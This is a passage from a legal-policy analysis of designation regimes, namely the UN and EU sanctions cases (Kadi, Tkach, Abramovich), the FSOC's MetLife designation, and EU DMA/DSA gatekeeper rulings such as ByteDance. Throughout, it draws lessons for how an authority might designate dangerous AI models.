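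The remaining allegation was partly true. In 1992 Kadi had hired Al-Ayadi to run the foundation's European offices, on the recommendation of a man the Committee described as an al-Qaeda financier. Kadi said he had no reason to suspect either man at the time, and noted that the UN had not listed them until 2001 and 2002. The judges thought these facts might have justified listing Kadi in 2002. But by 2008 the facts were sixteen years old and, without further support, could no longer justify keeping him on the list.

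The passage of time may matter even more for AI models. A test result that was accurate when an authority first designated a model can be weak evidence about that model a year later, after the developer has retrained it or changed its safeguards. Under the reasoning in Kadi II, the authority would need evidence that the danger still existed when it renewed the designation.

### Evidence that the person may not see

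The Court also set out how judges should handle closed evidence. The authority cannot withhold material from the judges because it is secret. The judges decide whether security or foreign relations prevent the authority from showing it to the listed person. If not, the authority may disclose it. If the authority refuses, the judges decide the case on the remaining material.

If the need for secrecy is real, the judges look for a compromise, such as giving the person a summary. They must also consider how much less the evidence proves because the person could not answer it. The Ninth Circuit had done nearly the opposite in *Al Haramain* by relying partly on classified documents to excuse due process breaches. Under the EU method, a secret test report on an AI model would carry less weight if the developer had grounds to dispute how the test was run but never got the chance.

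The method depends on governments being willing to show EU judges secret evidence. In 2015 the General Court adopted a special procedure for sensitive security material, which allows it in exceptional cases to base a judgment on evidence that one side has not seen. An authority that does not want to use the procedure can rely on public sources instead, but those may be too weak to prove the allegation.

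### The UN Ombudsperson

The first Kadi judgment put pressure on the Security Council, because European countries could not keep enforcing the UN list if their own courts kept annulling the measures. In December 2009 the Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson, which independently reviews listed people's requests for removal. The office covers the al-Qaeda list, which now includes Islamic State, but not the UN's other sanctions lists.

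The Ombudsperson first has four months to collect information from the countries concerned, then two months for dialogue with the petitioner, and can extend each period by two months. The Ombudsperson then reports to the Sanctions Committee and recommends keeping or removing the name. The recommendation depends on whether the available information provides a reasonable and credible basis for the listing now, so the petitioner can succeed without showing that the original decision was wrong.

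At first the Ombudsperson could only assist the Committee, and a single member could block a removal. Under Security Council Resolution 1989 of June 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends delisting, the sanctions end sixty days after the Committee finishes considering the report, unless all the members agree to keep them. If they do not all agree, any member can ask for the question to go to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. Kadi applied through the Ombudsperson, and the Committee removed him from the list in October 2012.

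By early 2024, the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) had completed 100 cases. The Committee had granted 70 delisting requests, removing 65 individuals and 28 entities from the list, and refused 30. The Office's next report, also from 2024, recorded one more person delisted, one kept on the list and four cases pending. As with OFAC's delistings, the success rate does not measure how many original listings were wrong, and people with good cases are also more likely to apply.

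Critics argue that the Ombudsperson is still not an independent tribunal. The Ombudsperson cannot order a removal or force a government to share intelligence, and the governments that drew up the list make the final decision. Successive Ombudspersons have also complained that the UN hires them on consultants' contracts, which give them little institutional protection. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights endorsed a Swiss court's view that the UN procedure was not an effective remedy, and the EU judges relied on that ruling in Kadi II.

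Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, replied that the procedure gives petitioners the substance of a fair hearing because they learn the case against them, answer it, and have it examined by someone who took no part in the listing. The Committee also followed the Ombudsperson's delisting recommendations throughout the office's first decade. That record is a good answer to the charge that the reviews are futile, but not to the objection about independence, because the Committee followed the recommendations by choice. Outsiders also cannot easily check the quality of the decisions, because the Ombudsperson's reports to the Committee are confidential and the Office never names unsuccessful petitioners.

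### Russia sanctions: thin and stale evidence

The EU imposes its sanctions over the war in Ukraine independently of the UN, where Russia has a veto. The Council of the EU chooses the names and collects its own evidence, so it is responsible for any gaps in the file. EU judges have annulled some of its decisions because the evidence was too weak. In 2023 the General Court annulled the listing of Violetta Prigozhina, whose son Yevgeny Prigozhin led the Wagner mercenary group, because a family tie alone did not show that she had supported the war. A few months later the Council expanded its criteria to cover people who benefit from a close relative who is a leading businessperson in Russia.

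In September 2026, an EU court held that the autocratic nature of the Russian government did not by itself justify freezing the assets of companies linked to Russia (Euronews, *Putin's regime not enough to freeze Russia-linked firms, EU rules*, 2026). Freezing a company's assets also requires evidence about that particular company.

Other decisions failed because the evidence was out of date. The Council listed the Russian senator Oleg Tkach in March 2022 for voting to ratify treaties with the two separatist regions in eastern Ukraine. In September 2026 the General Court annulled the Council's decisions of September 2024 and September 2025 to keep him on the list, as Meduza reported in *EU court overturns 2024 and 2025 sanctions decisions against former Russian senator* (2026). According to Kazakov (2026), in *С бывшего сенатора Олега Ткача частично сняли европейские санкции*, an article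 for the Russian state outlet Vesti, Tkach had left the senate in 2022, had held no state post since, and had acquired two new citizenships, which barred him from public office in Russia. The court accepted that he had withdrawn from Russian political life and that his 2022 vote was no longer enough to justify sanctioning him.

The Council has also won important cases. In September 2026 the General Court rejected a challenge by the billionaire Roman Abramovich, his third defeat according to Law360's *Roman Abramovich Loses 3rd EU Sanctions Challenge*. The court ruled that the Council had listed him over activities "providing substantial revenue" to Russia. That November the Court of Justice dismissed an appeal by German Khan, a co-founder of the Alfa Group conglomerate. The Moscow Times's *EU Court Rejects Russian Billionaire German Khan's Sanctions Appeal* (2026) reported that the Court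 upheld a ruling that there were sufficient grounds to keep him under sanctions. EU judges will uphold sanctions against wealthy Russians, but they expect evidence about the person.

### Winning in court and staying on the list

Tkach remained under sanctions after he won because the Council had renewed his listing again in March 2026, before the judgment, and he had to challenge that decision separately. Until September 2026 these sanctions lasted only six months at a time and court cases usually took much longer, so a judgment often concerned a decision that had already expired.

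The Council can also adopt a new decision on different grounds or under a different sanctions programme. In November 2026 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of sanctions that the Council had imposed on the Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc in May 2023, but he stayed on an updated list (*EU loses court battle over sanctions against convicted Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc*, The Insider, 2026). The businessman Mikhail Gutseriev came off the EU's Belarus list in October 2026 after years of legal challenges, but he was still under sanctions over Ukraine (*Russian billionaire Mikhail Gutseriev spent years fighting EU sanctions over Belarus*, Meduza, 2026).

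Relisting can be legitimate. New evidence may have appeared, and in Kadi I the court expressly gave the Council time to correct its procedure. Relisting becomes unfair when the authority repeats reasons a court has rejected, or when each new decision forces the person to start again before a court has ruled on the last one. An authority designating AI models could create the same problem by issuing a new designation for every minor version of a model while the developer's first case was still pending.

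### Who decides on renewal

Frequent renewal should help remove people who no longer belong on a list, because the authority has to review each name again. In the EU, it also gave every government leverage. All the member states had to agree every six months, so any one of them could threaten to let thousands of listings lapse unless the others dropped a particular name.

In September 2026, Slovakia and France wanted the EU to remove the billionaire Alisher Usmanov from its sanctions list. Luxembourg then asked for the removal of Mikhail Fridman, who had built up the Alfa Group with Khan. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *EU hebt Sanktionen gegen russische Milliardäre auf*, diplomats linked the French position to a plan to free French citizens from prison in Azerbaijan, which had lobbied for Usmanov. Latvia objected but gave way hours before all the sanctions would have expired.

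In return for the removals, the governments renewed the remaining listings, more than 3,000, until September 2029. A spokesperson for Ireland, which chaired the negotiations, said the longer period "enhances the durability and predictability" of the sanctions (The Insider, *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years, lifts restrictions on billionaires*, 2026). It also gives governments fewer opportunities to bargain over names. But it removes the regular occasion for checking whether the evidence is still current, and Tkach's case shows that the Council could miss outdated evidence even when it reviewed the list every six months.

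Ostfriesen-Zeitung also reported a concern that the bargain would lead other listed Russians to cite Usmanov's removal in their own lawsuits, since the EU had described him as especially close to President Vladimir Putin. Khan lost his appeal seven weeks after Fridman, his former business partner, came off the list. The evidence against the two men may have differed, but the reported reasons for removing Fridman concerned the votes needed to keep the other sanctions in place.

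## Systemic financial firms, 2010 to the present: MetLife and the duty to reason about risk

The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of US financial regulators, can designate a company that is solvent and has broken no law. It has to show what could happen to the economy if the company got into trouble, whereas authorities in the terrorism and sanctions cases mostly had to show what someone had done. An authority that designates an AI model before anyone has misused it would be in a similar position to the Council. The insurer MetLife is the only company to have challenged such a designation in court, and it won because a judge found the Council's reasoning about risk inadequate.

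### Why Congress gave the Council this power

Before the 2008 financial crisis, federal supervision of large nonbank financial companies was often weak. One of them, the insurer AIG, had sold guarantees on mortgage-related securities and could not pay when customers demanded collateral. The government eventually committed about $182 billion to rescuing AIG. It did not rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers, whose bankruptcy spread panic through the credit markets.

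The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Council on the theory that each regulator had watched only its own part of the financial system. According to the Paul, Weiss law firm memo *Resistance Is Not Always Futile* (2016), the Treasury Secretary chairs the Council, and its nine other voting members are the heads of the federal financial regulators and an insurance expert whom the President appoints.

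Section 113 of the Act lets the Council place a non-bank financial company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Federal Reserve must then set stricter rules on matters such as the company's capital, cash reserves and plans for its failure. The company must register within 180 days, under the U.S. Code's *Registration of nonbank financial companies supervised by the Board of Governors*.

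### The procedure in section 113

The U.S. Code's *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* (2011) lets the Council designate a company on either of two grounds. One is that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. The other is that the company's size, its links to other firms or the nature of its activities could threaten that stability, whether or not the company is in distress.

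Congress listed ten factors for the Council to consider. They include how much the company has borrowed, how heavily it relies on short-term funding, its dealings with other large financial firms, its importance as a lender, and how closely other agencies already regulate it. An eleventh entry covers any other "risk-related factors" that the Council "deems appropriate". The list does not mention the cost of a designation to the company.

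At least two-thirds of the serving voting members must support a designation, including the Treasury Secretary, and they cannot delegate the decision. The procedure has a deadline at almost every step:

1. The Council sends the company written notice of the proposed designation and explains the basis for it.
2. The company has 30 days to request a hearing.
3. The Council must schedule the hearing within 30 days of the request. The company can submit written material, but it can present witnesses or oral argument only if the Council agrees.
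4. The Council has 60 days after the hearing to issue its final decision with a statement of reasons. If the company does not request a hearing, the Council must decide within 10 days after the time for requesting one runs out.
5. The company has 30 days to sue, either where it has its head office or in Washington.

These limits allow about 120 days between the notice and the final decision. The Council must also consult the company's main regulator before it decides.

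In an emergency, two-thirds of the Council's members, again including the Treasury Secretary, can vote to skip or change these steps. The Council must tell the company within 24 hours. The company then has 10 days to request a hearing, the Council has 15 days to hold it, and a final decision must follow within 30 days after that. A company would wait at most about eight weeks for a decision, whereas the charity KindHearts spent years under an interim freeze. A law on AI models could use a similar timetable for interim measures.

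The Council has to re-evaluate every designation at least once a year. But removing a designation takes the same vote as making one, two-thirds of the ten voting members, including the Treasury Secretary. The Secretary alone, or any four members, can therefore keep a company designated even if everyone else thinks the danger has passed.

A court can review only whether the designation was arbitrary and capricious, and it must either dismiss the lawsuit or order the Council to rescind the designation. Unlike the D.C. Circuit in the terrorism cases, it cannot leave the designation in place while the Council corrects its mistake (remand without vacatur). A company that wins is therefore released from the designation at once, even if the Council made only a procedural mistake and the company is dangerous.

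### Four designations and four exits

The Council has designated four companies under section 113: AIG and GE Capital (General Electric's finance arm) in July 2013, Prudential Financial in September 2013, and MetLife in December 2014.

General Electric announced in April 2015 that it would sell most of GE Capital. The Council rescinded GE Capital's designation in June 2016 because the company had more than halved its assets, given up its US banks and reduced its short-term borrowing. AIG had also become smaller and less entangled with other firms by the time the Council rescinded its designation in September 2017. Prudential did not restructure on that scale, and the Council rescinded its designation in October 2018 partly because of a new analysis of how much damage its failure would do. No company has held the designation since then.

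MetLife was the only one of the four to sue, but it was also restructuring. In January 2016 it announced it would separate its US retail business from the rest of the company, partly to spare that business the capital costs of designation.

These exits are arguably a success for the law, since a company that breaks itself up to escape supervision may leave the financial system safer. They also make the cost of a designation hard to predict, because the Council cannot know whether a company will accept the new rules or reorganise to avoid them.

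### How the Council designated MetLife

The Council published guidance in 2012 on how it would choose companies. In the first stage, a company with at least $50 billion in assets moved on if it also exceeded one of five other limits, such as $20 billion of debt. Exceeding the limits did not automatically lead to designation. In the second stage, the Council's staff studied the selected companies using mainly public information and regulators' files. A company learned that it was under scrutiny only at the third stage, an in-depth evaluation.

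MetLife reached that stage on 16 July 2013. Over the next fourteen months it met the Council's staff twelve times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. The Council proposed the designation on 4 September 2014, held a hearing on 3 November and made the designation final on 18 December by nine votes to one. The member with insurance expertise voted against.

MetLife was the largest publicly traded US insurer, with about $900 billion in assets. The Council found that MetLife's financial distress could hurt the wider economy in two ways. Firms that had lent to it or had contracts with it could lose money, and it could be forced to sell assets so quickly that prices collapsed. The Council thought existing regulation would not prevent this, and that MetLife was so complex that winding it up would prolong the uncertainty.

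MetLife sued in January 2015, and Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal trial court in Washington cancelled the designation on 30 March 2016, 573 days after the Council had proposed it. The Council took 105 of those days to reach its final decision, and the designation was in force for the other 468. Counting from July 2013, when MetLife first learned of the evaluation, the whole process took 988 days. An AI developer might release several new models in that time, so a court could easily end up ruling on a model that nobody still uses.

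### The Council departed from its own guidance

Collyer (2016), the judge's opinion in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, found that the Council had departed from its 2012 guidance in two ways without explaining why. One departure concerned how likely MetLife was to fall into financial distress.

The guidance had sorted the statutory factors into six categories. Three of them (size, links to other firms, and whether others could replace the company's services) were meant to measure how much damage the company's distress would do. The other three (borrowing, the risk of running short of cash, and the extent of existing regulation) were meant to measure how vulnerable the company was to distress. In its MetLife decision, the Council used all six to measure damage. It assumed that MetLife was already in distress and asked only what would follow.

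The Council was free to change its approach. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency may replace a policy without proving that the new one is better, as long as it shows that it knows it is changing course and gives good reasons. The Council's lawyer told Collyer that its position had been "consistent all the way along". He also argued that if the position had changed, the Council had explained why by warning that a test of vulnerability would be "falsely precise". The judge replied that this remark was about what the statute required, and that the Council had never acknowledged abandoning the guidance.

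The Council described the document as guidance, but Collyer noted that an agency must explain a change even to a rule that only interprets a statute. MetLife had also relied on the published approach in its submissions. An authority that publishes a test for dangerous AI models could replace it when better ones appeared, but it would likewise have to announce and explain the change, preferably before the developer had prepared its answer.

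### A list of exposures without a forecast

The guidance had defined a threat to financial stability as a disruption of the financial system severe enough to cause "significant damage on the broader economy". Collyer found that the Council had departed from this definition too, because it never showed how MetLife's distress would cause damage on that scale.

The Council had mostly added up the amounts that other firms had at stake, and Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". For example, investors held $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife security, and the Council concluded that these investors "could sustain losses". It did not estimate how large the losses would be, which institutions could not absorb them, or how the damage would then spread.

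MetLife had asked the Council to subtract $48.7 billion of exposures backed by collateral, since creditors can sell collateral to recover their money. The Council refused because such sales could push down asset prices and hurt other firms. This concern was plausible, but it was about forced sales instead of direct losses, and the Council quantified neither. It also stressed that its totals were "not estimates of market participants' expected losses".

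Collyer thought this method would have better suited the other statutory ground, under which a company's size and links to other firms can themselves pose the threat. The Council had instead chosen the ground about distress, so it had to connect the distress to serious economic damage.

An authority could make the same mistake with an AI model. A list of the dangerous tasks a model completed in tests resembles the Council's list of exposures. If the statute defines danger by what a model can do, such a list may be enough, allowing for uncertainty in the tests. But if it requires a threat to public safety, the authority must also explain who could use the capability, what else they would need, and how serious the harm would be.

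### The refusal to consider cost

The Council had also openly refused, on principle, to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. Collyer held this unlawful under *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2015, after the Council had designated MetLife.

That case concerned limits on toxic emissions from power plants. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate the plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The agency estimated that compliance would cost $9.6 billion a year but treated the figure as irrelevant to whether to regulate at all. The Supreme Court held that "appropriate" required some attention to cost, although the agency did not have to put a dollar value on every advantage and disadvantage.

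Section 113 also uses the word "appropriate" in its entry on other risk-related factors. The Council argued that cost to the company was not related to risk. Collyer replied that the Council's own guidance treated a company's vulnerability to distress as part of the risk. MetLife had claimed that the new rules would cost it billions of dollars and might weaken it, and the Council had not responded.

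The Council also objected that nobody could know what the Federal Reserve's rules for designated insurers would cost, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written them. Collyer rejected this argument because the Council's decision had said that cost did not matter, not that the Council would consider it later. As in the terrorism and Pentagon cases, the court judged the decision only on the reasons the authority gave at the time.

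### What the judge did not decide

Collyer did not find that MetLife was safe. The law professor Hal Scott stressed this in The Washington Times (2016), after Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew criticised her for overturning the Council's conclusion.

She left open whether the Constitution required a fairer procedure, because she had already found enough reasons to cancel the designation. MetLife had raised due process and the separation of powers, and according to Paul, Weiss she had shown interest in both at the oral hearing. She also did not decide whether section 113 itself requires the Council to assess a company's vulnerability. She ruled that the Council had promised to do so and then had not. On appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked for the broader holding, arguing in their brief that the text of section 113 makes such an assessment a condition of any designation.

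Collyer rejected MetLife's argument that it was ineligible for designation. Section 113 applies only to companies that earn at least 85 per cent of their revenue from financial activities or hold at least 85 per cent of their assets in connection with them, and MetLife contended that its foreign insurance business did not count towards either threshold. Because Collyer ruled that it did, the Council could have tried to designate MetLife again.

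### The case against the ruling

The main criticism is that nobody can calculate the probability of a rare disaster. Lew said that the Council had a duty to address "very low probability events", and that before the crisis the failure of AIG or Lehman would also have seemed highly unlikely. *Brief of Professors of Law and Finance as Amici Curiae Supporting Defendant* (Andrias, Barr and colleagues, 2015) had taken the Council's side before the ruling. According to a Paul, Weiss memo, the Council and its supporters argued that such predictions cannot be proved mathematically, and that this is why Congress required only that distress "could" pose a threat. One of the people who wrote the memo had worked on the case for the Treasury.

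Suppose a company's collapse would cost the economy $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year if the annual chance of collapse is one in a thousand, and $100 million a year if it is one in ten thousand. A designation that cost $500 million a year and reliably prevented the collapse would be worthwhile in the first case and wasteful in the second. There have been too few collapses of this kind to tell the two probabilities apart.

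This example shows why a regulator might prefer to assume distress and study only the damage, about which it has more evidence. But it also shows that a regulator using this method cannot tell whether a designation is worth its cost. Macey (2015), a law professor, objected in testimony to a House committee before the ruling that the Council had used highly unlikely scenarios, including a bank-style run by customers. He thought the statute required the Council to examine distress as it could plausibly occur at an insurer.

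The criticism is stronger against the ruling on cost. Congress named ten specific factors without mentioning cost, while other parts of the same Act expressly require agencies to weigh costs. The word "appropriate" described the decision to regulate in the Clean Air Act, but in section 113 it describes only which additional risk-related factors the Council may consider. Collyer's answer also depended heavily on the 2012 guidance. If the Council no longer treated vulnerability as part of the risk, it would be harder to argue that a cost that made MetLife more vulnerable was a risk-related factor.

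The objection is weaker against her ruling on the missing forecast. The Council could have estimated losses under several scenarios without claiming to know how likely each was. Bank regulators already run stress tests of this kind, and MetLife had criticised the Council for not using such methods. Even a wide range of estimates, with stated assumptions, would have given the judge something to review.

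In its memo, Paul, Weiss observed that the errors could be seen as "foot faults", minor procedural breaches that the Council could avoid next time by amending its guidance and considering cost. But the firm also warned that Collyer's demand for figures might be impossible to meet without a great advance in forecasting methods. She had criticised the Council's predictions for departing from its guidance, so she had not examined in detail how much deference an agency's expert predictions deserve.

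### The abandoned appeal

Lew complained that the ruling left MetLife with "even less oversight than before the financial crisis", as Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reported. The government appealed within days, and the D.C. Circuit heard argument that October. Donald Trump then became president and ordered the Treasury to review how the Council designated companies. In January 2018 the Council and MetLife agreed to end the appeal.

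The D.C. Circuit therefore never decided whether Collyer was right, and her opinion does not bind other judges. It was still very influential, because the Council soon adopted most of what she demanded.

### Guidance that changes with the government

The Council has replaced its guidance twice since 2012 and proposed a third replacement in the Federal Register (2026). The versions differ on the questions MetLife and the Council disputed.

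| Version | Starts with activities, not firms | Assesses likelihood of distress | Weighs cost against benefit | Damage that counts as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | No | Promised, but not done for MetLife | No | "Significant damage" to the economy |
| 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Severe damage" to the economy |
| 2023 | No | No | No | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy |
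| 2026 proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Severe damage" to the economy |

The Council issued the 2019 guidance under the first Trump administration and the 2023 guidance under the Biden administration. Both times it acknowledged that it was changing course and gave reasons, the steps Collyer had found missing. Since 2019 its rules have also required it to seek public comment before amending the guidance. A company can therefore see which test applies, but it cannot count on that test lasting past the next election. A developer deciding how to train a model over several years would have the same difficulty if an AI authority kept its main criteria in guidance rather than in the statute.

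The second Trump administration began revising the guidance in 2025. The minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2025) record a briefing on it on 11 December. The Council's members voted unanimously on 25 March 2026 to publish the new proposal, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026), and the public had until 14 May to comment.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) linked the proposed cost-benefit analysis to Collyer's opinion. But the Council has also accepted part of the criticism of her ruling. It would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely, and it would put a number on the likelihood only where possible. Where it could not, it would consider market data, accounts and the history of companies that had failed. This compromise seems workable for AI models too. An authority could be required to explain what makes a harmful event more or less likely without having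 to invent a percentage.

The proposal would add a step before designation in which the Council identifies what the company or its regulators could do to remove the danger. GE Capital had to work out for itself how to lose the label after the Council imposed it. An early list of remedies could achieve the same reduction in risk without a designation or a lawsuit.

Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), which the consumer group wrote with Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund and the Sierra Club, opposed the extra steps, arguing that they would make it harder to designate firms that threaten financial stability. The law firm Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) agreed that the proposal would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation", but did not object to it. Every added test also gives a company another ground to sue.

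The 2023 guidance was still in force in the autumn of 2026. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) reports that at the July meeting, staff presented the public comments and the Council said it would keep working on a final version. The Council met again on 29 September, but *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports votes only on its budget and the minutes of the previous meeting.

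### Regulating activities instead of firms

Under the 2019 guidance and the 2026 proposal, the Council would look first for dangerous activities across the financial system and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider designating a company only if that failed. If several insurers lend out securities in the same risky way, for example, a rule covering all of them would address the whole risk. Designating only the largest would burden it alone, and the lending might move to its competitors. The Council also argues that existing regulators know the companies and products better than it does.

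In *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), the Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, welcomed the change. Fund managers would also be subject to an activity rule, but they would avoid the Federal Reserve supervision that follows a designation.

The activities-first approach works only if some regulator has authority over the activity and is willing to use it. Under Dodd-Frank, the Council can recommend stricter rules to another agency but cannot impose them. A company may also be dangerous because it combines activities that are tolerable separately, as when an insurer with long-term obligations also borrows heavily for short periods. The Council gave a related reason when it dropped the approach in 2023, saying it wanted to be able to respond to a threat whatever its source.

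For AI, an activity rule might require every developer to test for biological risks before publishing a model's weights. The rule would treat competitors alike, and under the reasoning in *Bi-Metallic* it would not require a separate hearing for each of them. But it would miss a model whose danger its drafters had not foreseen, and an authority that had to try general rules first could lose months before it could act on that model. To limit such delays, the 2026 proposal would have the Council write to the responsible agency and ask for a written plan by a set date, though the agency would still decide whether to act.

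## Large online platforms in the EU, 2022 to the present: thresholds that can be rebutted

The Financial Stability Oversight Council had to explain how trouble at MetLife could damage the economy, and a judge found its explanation inadequate. The EU gave the European Commission an easier task with large online platforms. Two 2022 laws set numerical thresholds, based mainly on numbers of users, and the Commission doesn't have to forecast any harm to designate a company that exceeds them. Under one of these laws, the company can try to show that the numbers are misleading. EU courts have upheld most of the designations that companies have challenged.

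### Two laws and two tests

The Digital Markets Act aims to keep online markets open to competition. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers, such as an app store or a search engine. Among other restrictions, a gatekeeper may not favour its own products over those of competitors. If it breaks the rules, it can be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

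The Act sets three requirements in words and attaches a numerical threshold to each. Meeting a threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that stands unless the company disproves it.

| Requirement | Threshold that creates the presumption |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service in at least three member states |
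| A service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | The same user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

A company must notify the Commission within two months of meeting the thresholds. The Commission must decide within 45 working days of receiving complete information, and a designated company has six months to comply. The Commission can also investigate and designate a service that falls below the thresholds. In April 2024 it designated the iPad's operating system, which had slightly too few users but eleven times the required number of business users.

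The Digital Services Act requires "very large" platforms and search engines to assess illegal content and other risks to society every year and to pay for independent audits. A service is very large if it has an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Platforms publish their own user numbers every six months. These duties start four months after the Commission notifies a platform of its designation, and the designation ends if the platform stays below the threshold for a full year.

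A platform can dispute the user count, but it cannot avoid designation by proving that it is harmless. If the Commission relies on figures other than those the platform published, it must give the platform ten working days to comment. The test works almost like an automatic threshold, but the duties begin only after the Commission issues a decision naming the platform, and the platform can challenge that decision in court.

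### How a company rebuts the presumption

Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act requires a company to submit its rebuttal with its notification. The company must show that, because of the circumstances in which its service operates, it does not meet at least one of the three requirements even though it exceeds the thresholds. If its arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption, the Commission can reject them and designate the company. If they do, the Commission can open a market investigation, which it aims to finish within five months. The Commission has accepted some rebuttals without an investigation.

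In September 2023 the Commission designated six companies for 22 services. It accepted at once that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser were not important gateways, although all three had met the thresholds. A business can email a Gmail user from an account with any provider, so Gmail's large user base does not by itself force businesses to go through Google. The Commission opened market investigations into Apple's iMessage and three Microsoft services (the search engine Bing, the browser Edge and Microsoft Advertising). It closed them in February 2024 without designating any of the four.

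In that first round, the Commission did not designate seven of the 29 services that met the thresholds, or about a quarter. If it judged those seven correctly, relying on the thresholds alone would have led it to designate all seven wrongly.

The browser maker Opera challenged the decision on Edge. As The Next Web's *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper* (2026) reported, Opera argued that Windows users must use Edge to download any rival browser, even if few keep using it afterwards. The General Court dismissed the challenge in September 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-357/24* (2026), the Commission was entitled to rely on Edge's low usage compared with other browsers. PPC Land (2026) reported that the court cited a usage figure of 5.8 per cent. The court also accepted that Microsoft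 had limited control over Edge because the browser runs on the Blink engine, and that installing Edge on every Windows computer was not enough to make it an important gateway.

Although Opera lost, the court accepted that it had the right to sue over the Commission's failure to designate a competitor. Outsiders can therefore challenge a missed designation, which DJI could not do in its case against the Pentagon. However, an outsider must show that the decision affects it directly and individually. A competing AI developer might be able to show this, but a member of the public worried about a dangerous model probably could not.

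### ByteDance and the standard of proof

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and argued that the presumptions should not apply to it. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, ByteDance replied a week later, and the Commission designated it on 5 September. ByteDance sued, which led to the first ruling on a designation under the Act, *ByteDance v Commission* (General Court of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court*, 2024).

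ByteDance accepted that it had met the thresholds. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the required number. The company argued that it only had to raise doubts about the presumptions to be entitled to a market investigation. The court disagreed because the Act uses the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". A company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in question, but need not disprove them conclusively.

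The court did rule that a company can use arguments that are not expressed in figures, as long as they relate directly to one of the presumptions. But ByteDance's own arguments failed:

- **Low revenue in Europe.** ByteDance's EU turnover was below €7.5 billion. The Commission had called this irrelevant because the company met the alternative test of market value. The court held that this was a legal error, since low turnover could support a rebuttal in combination with other evidence. But it was not enough alone, and ByteDance's other evidence had failed.
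- **Value earned in China.** ByteDance said that its high market value came mainly from its Chinese business. The court answered that the Act counts worldwide value, and that ByteDance could use its wealth from China to strengthen TikTok in Europe.
- **No ecosystem.** ByteDance argued that, unlike Meta, it did not have a family of connected services that made it hard for users to leave. The court held that a single service can be an important gateway.
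- **Competition from larger platforms.** ByteDance called itself a challenger to Facebook and Instagram. The court agreed that this had been true in 2018, but TikTok had since grown to about half the size of each.
- **The purpose of the Act.** ByteDance said that designation would burden a challenger with compliance costs and so protect the established platforms. The Commission could disregard this argument because it did not address any of the three presumptions.

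The last point shows how much the thresholds help the Commission. The judge in the MetLife case faulted the US regulators for ignoring the cost of designation, but under the Digital Markets Act the cost to the company does not affect whether it is a gatekeeper.

ByteDance also complained that the Commission had accepted similar arguments from other companies. The court replied that those decisions concerned other types of service, and that the Commission must assess each case individually.

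### Errors in the hearing

The Act's express provision on hearings did not cover a designation made without a market investigation, but the court held that ByteDance had the right to be heard under Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission had largely respected that right, having met the company at least four times before the notification and once more in August 2023.

But the Commission had never told ByteDance that it believed the company did have an ecosystem, which included the video-editing app CapCut. This breached ByteDance's right to be heard. The Commission also hadn't asked for comments on its claim that people used TikTok more intensively than other social networks, for which it cited two online articles.

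Under EU law, a company that was denied a proper hearing has to show only that the possibility of a different decision "cannot be totally ruled out". That is an easier test than the one the Ninth Circuit applied to the Al Haramain charity, but ByteDance still failed it. The Commission had reasoned mainly on the assumption that ByteDance had no ecosystem, so the disputed finding made no difference. On the intensity of use, ByteDance did not deny that people spent more time on TikTok.

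The court also refused to consider a chart of TikTok's competitors because ByteDance had not given it to the Commission. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would need to have its test results ready when it notified the authority, and could not introduce better ones in court.

Verfassungsblog (2024) criticised the ruling for limiting the rights of the defence by reversing the burden of proof. The second Kadi judgment, by contrast, put the burden on the authority. The reversal is easier to defend for platforms, because a platform knows far more about its users and business than the Commission does, whereas Kadi had to answer allegations whose sources he had never seen.

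### The appeal

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice in September 2024. According to a Wolters Kluwer report, it argued at the hearing in May 2026 that Article 3(5) contains two tests and that the General Court had merged them. ByteDance argued that a company should need less evidence to obtain a market investigation than to avoid designation outright.

On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court, proposed dismissing the appeal. The opinion covers only some of ByteDance's arguments and does not bind the judges, who usually rule some months later. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard but described it as requiring the company's arguments to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Biondi also called the word "exceptionally" unfortunate,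 which seems fair because a quarter of the services in the first round avoided designation.

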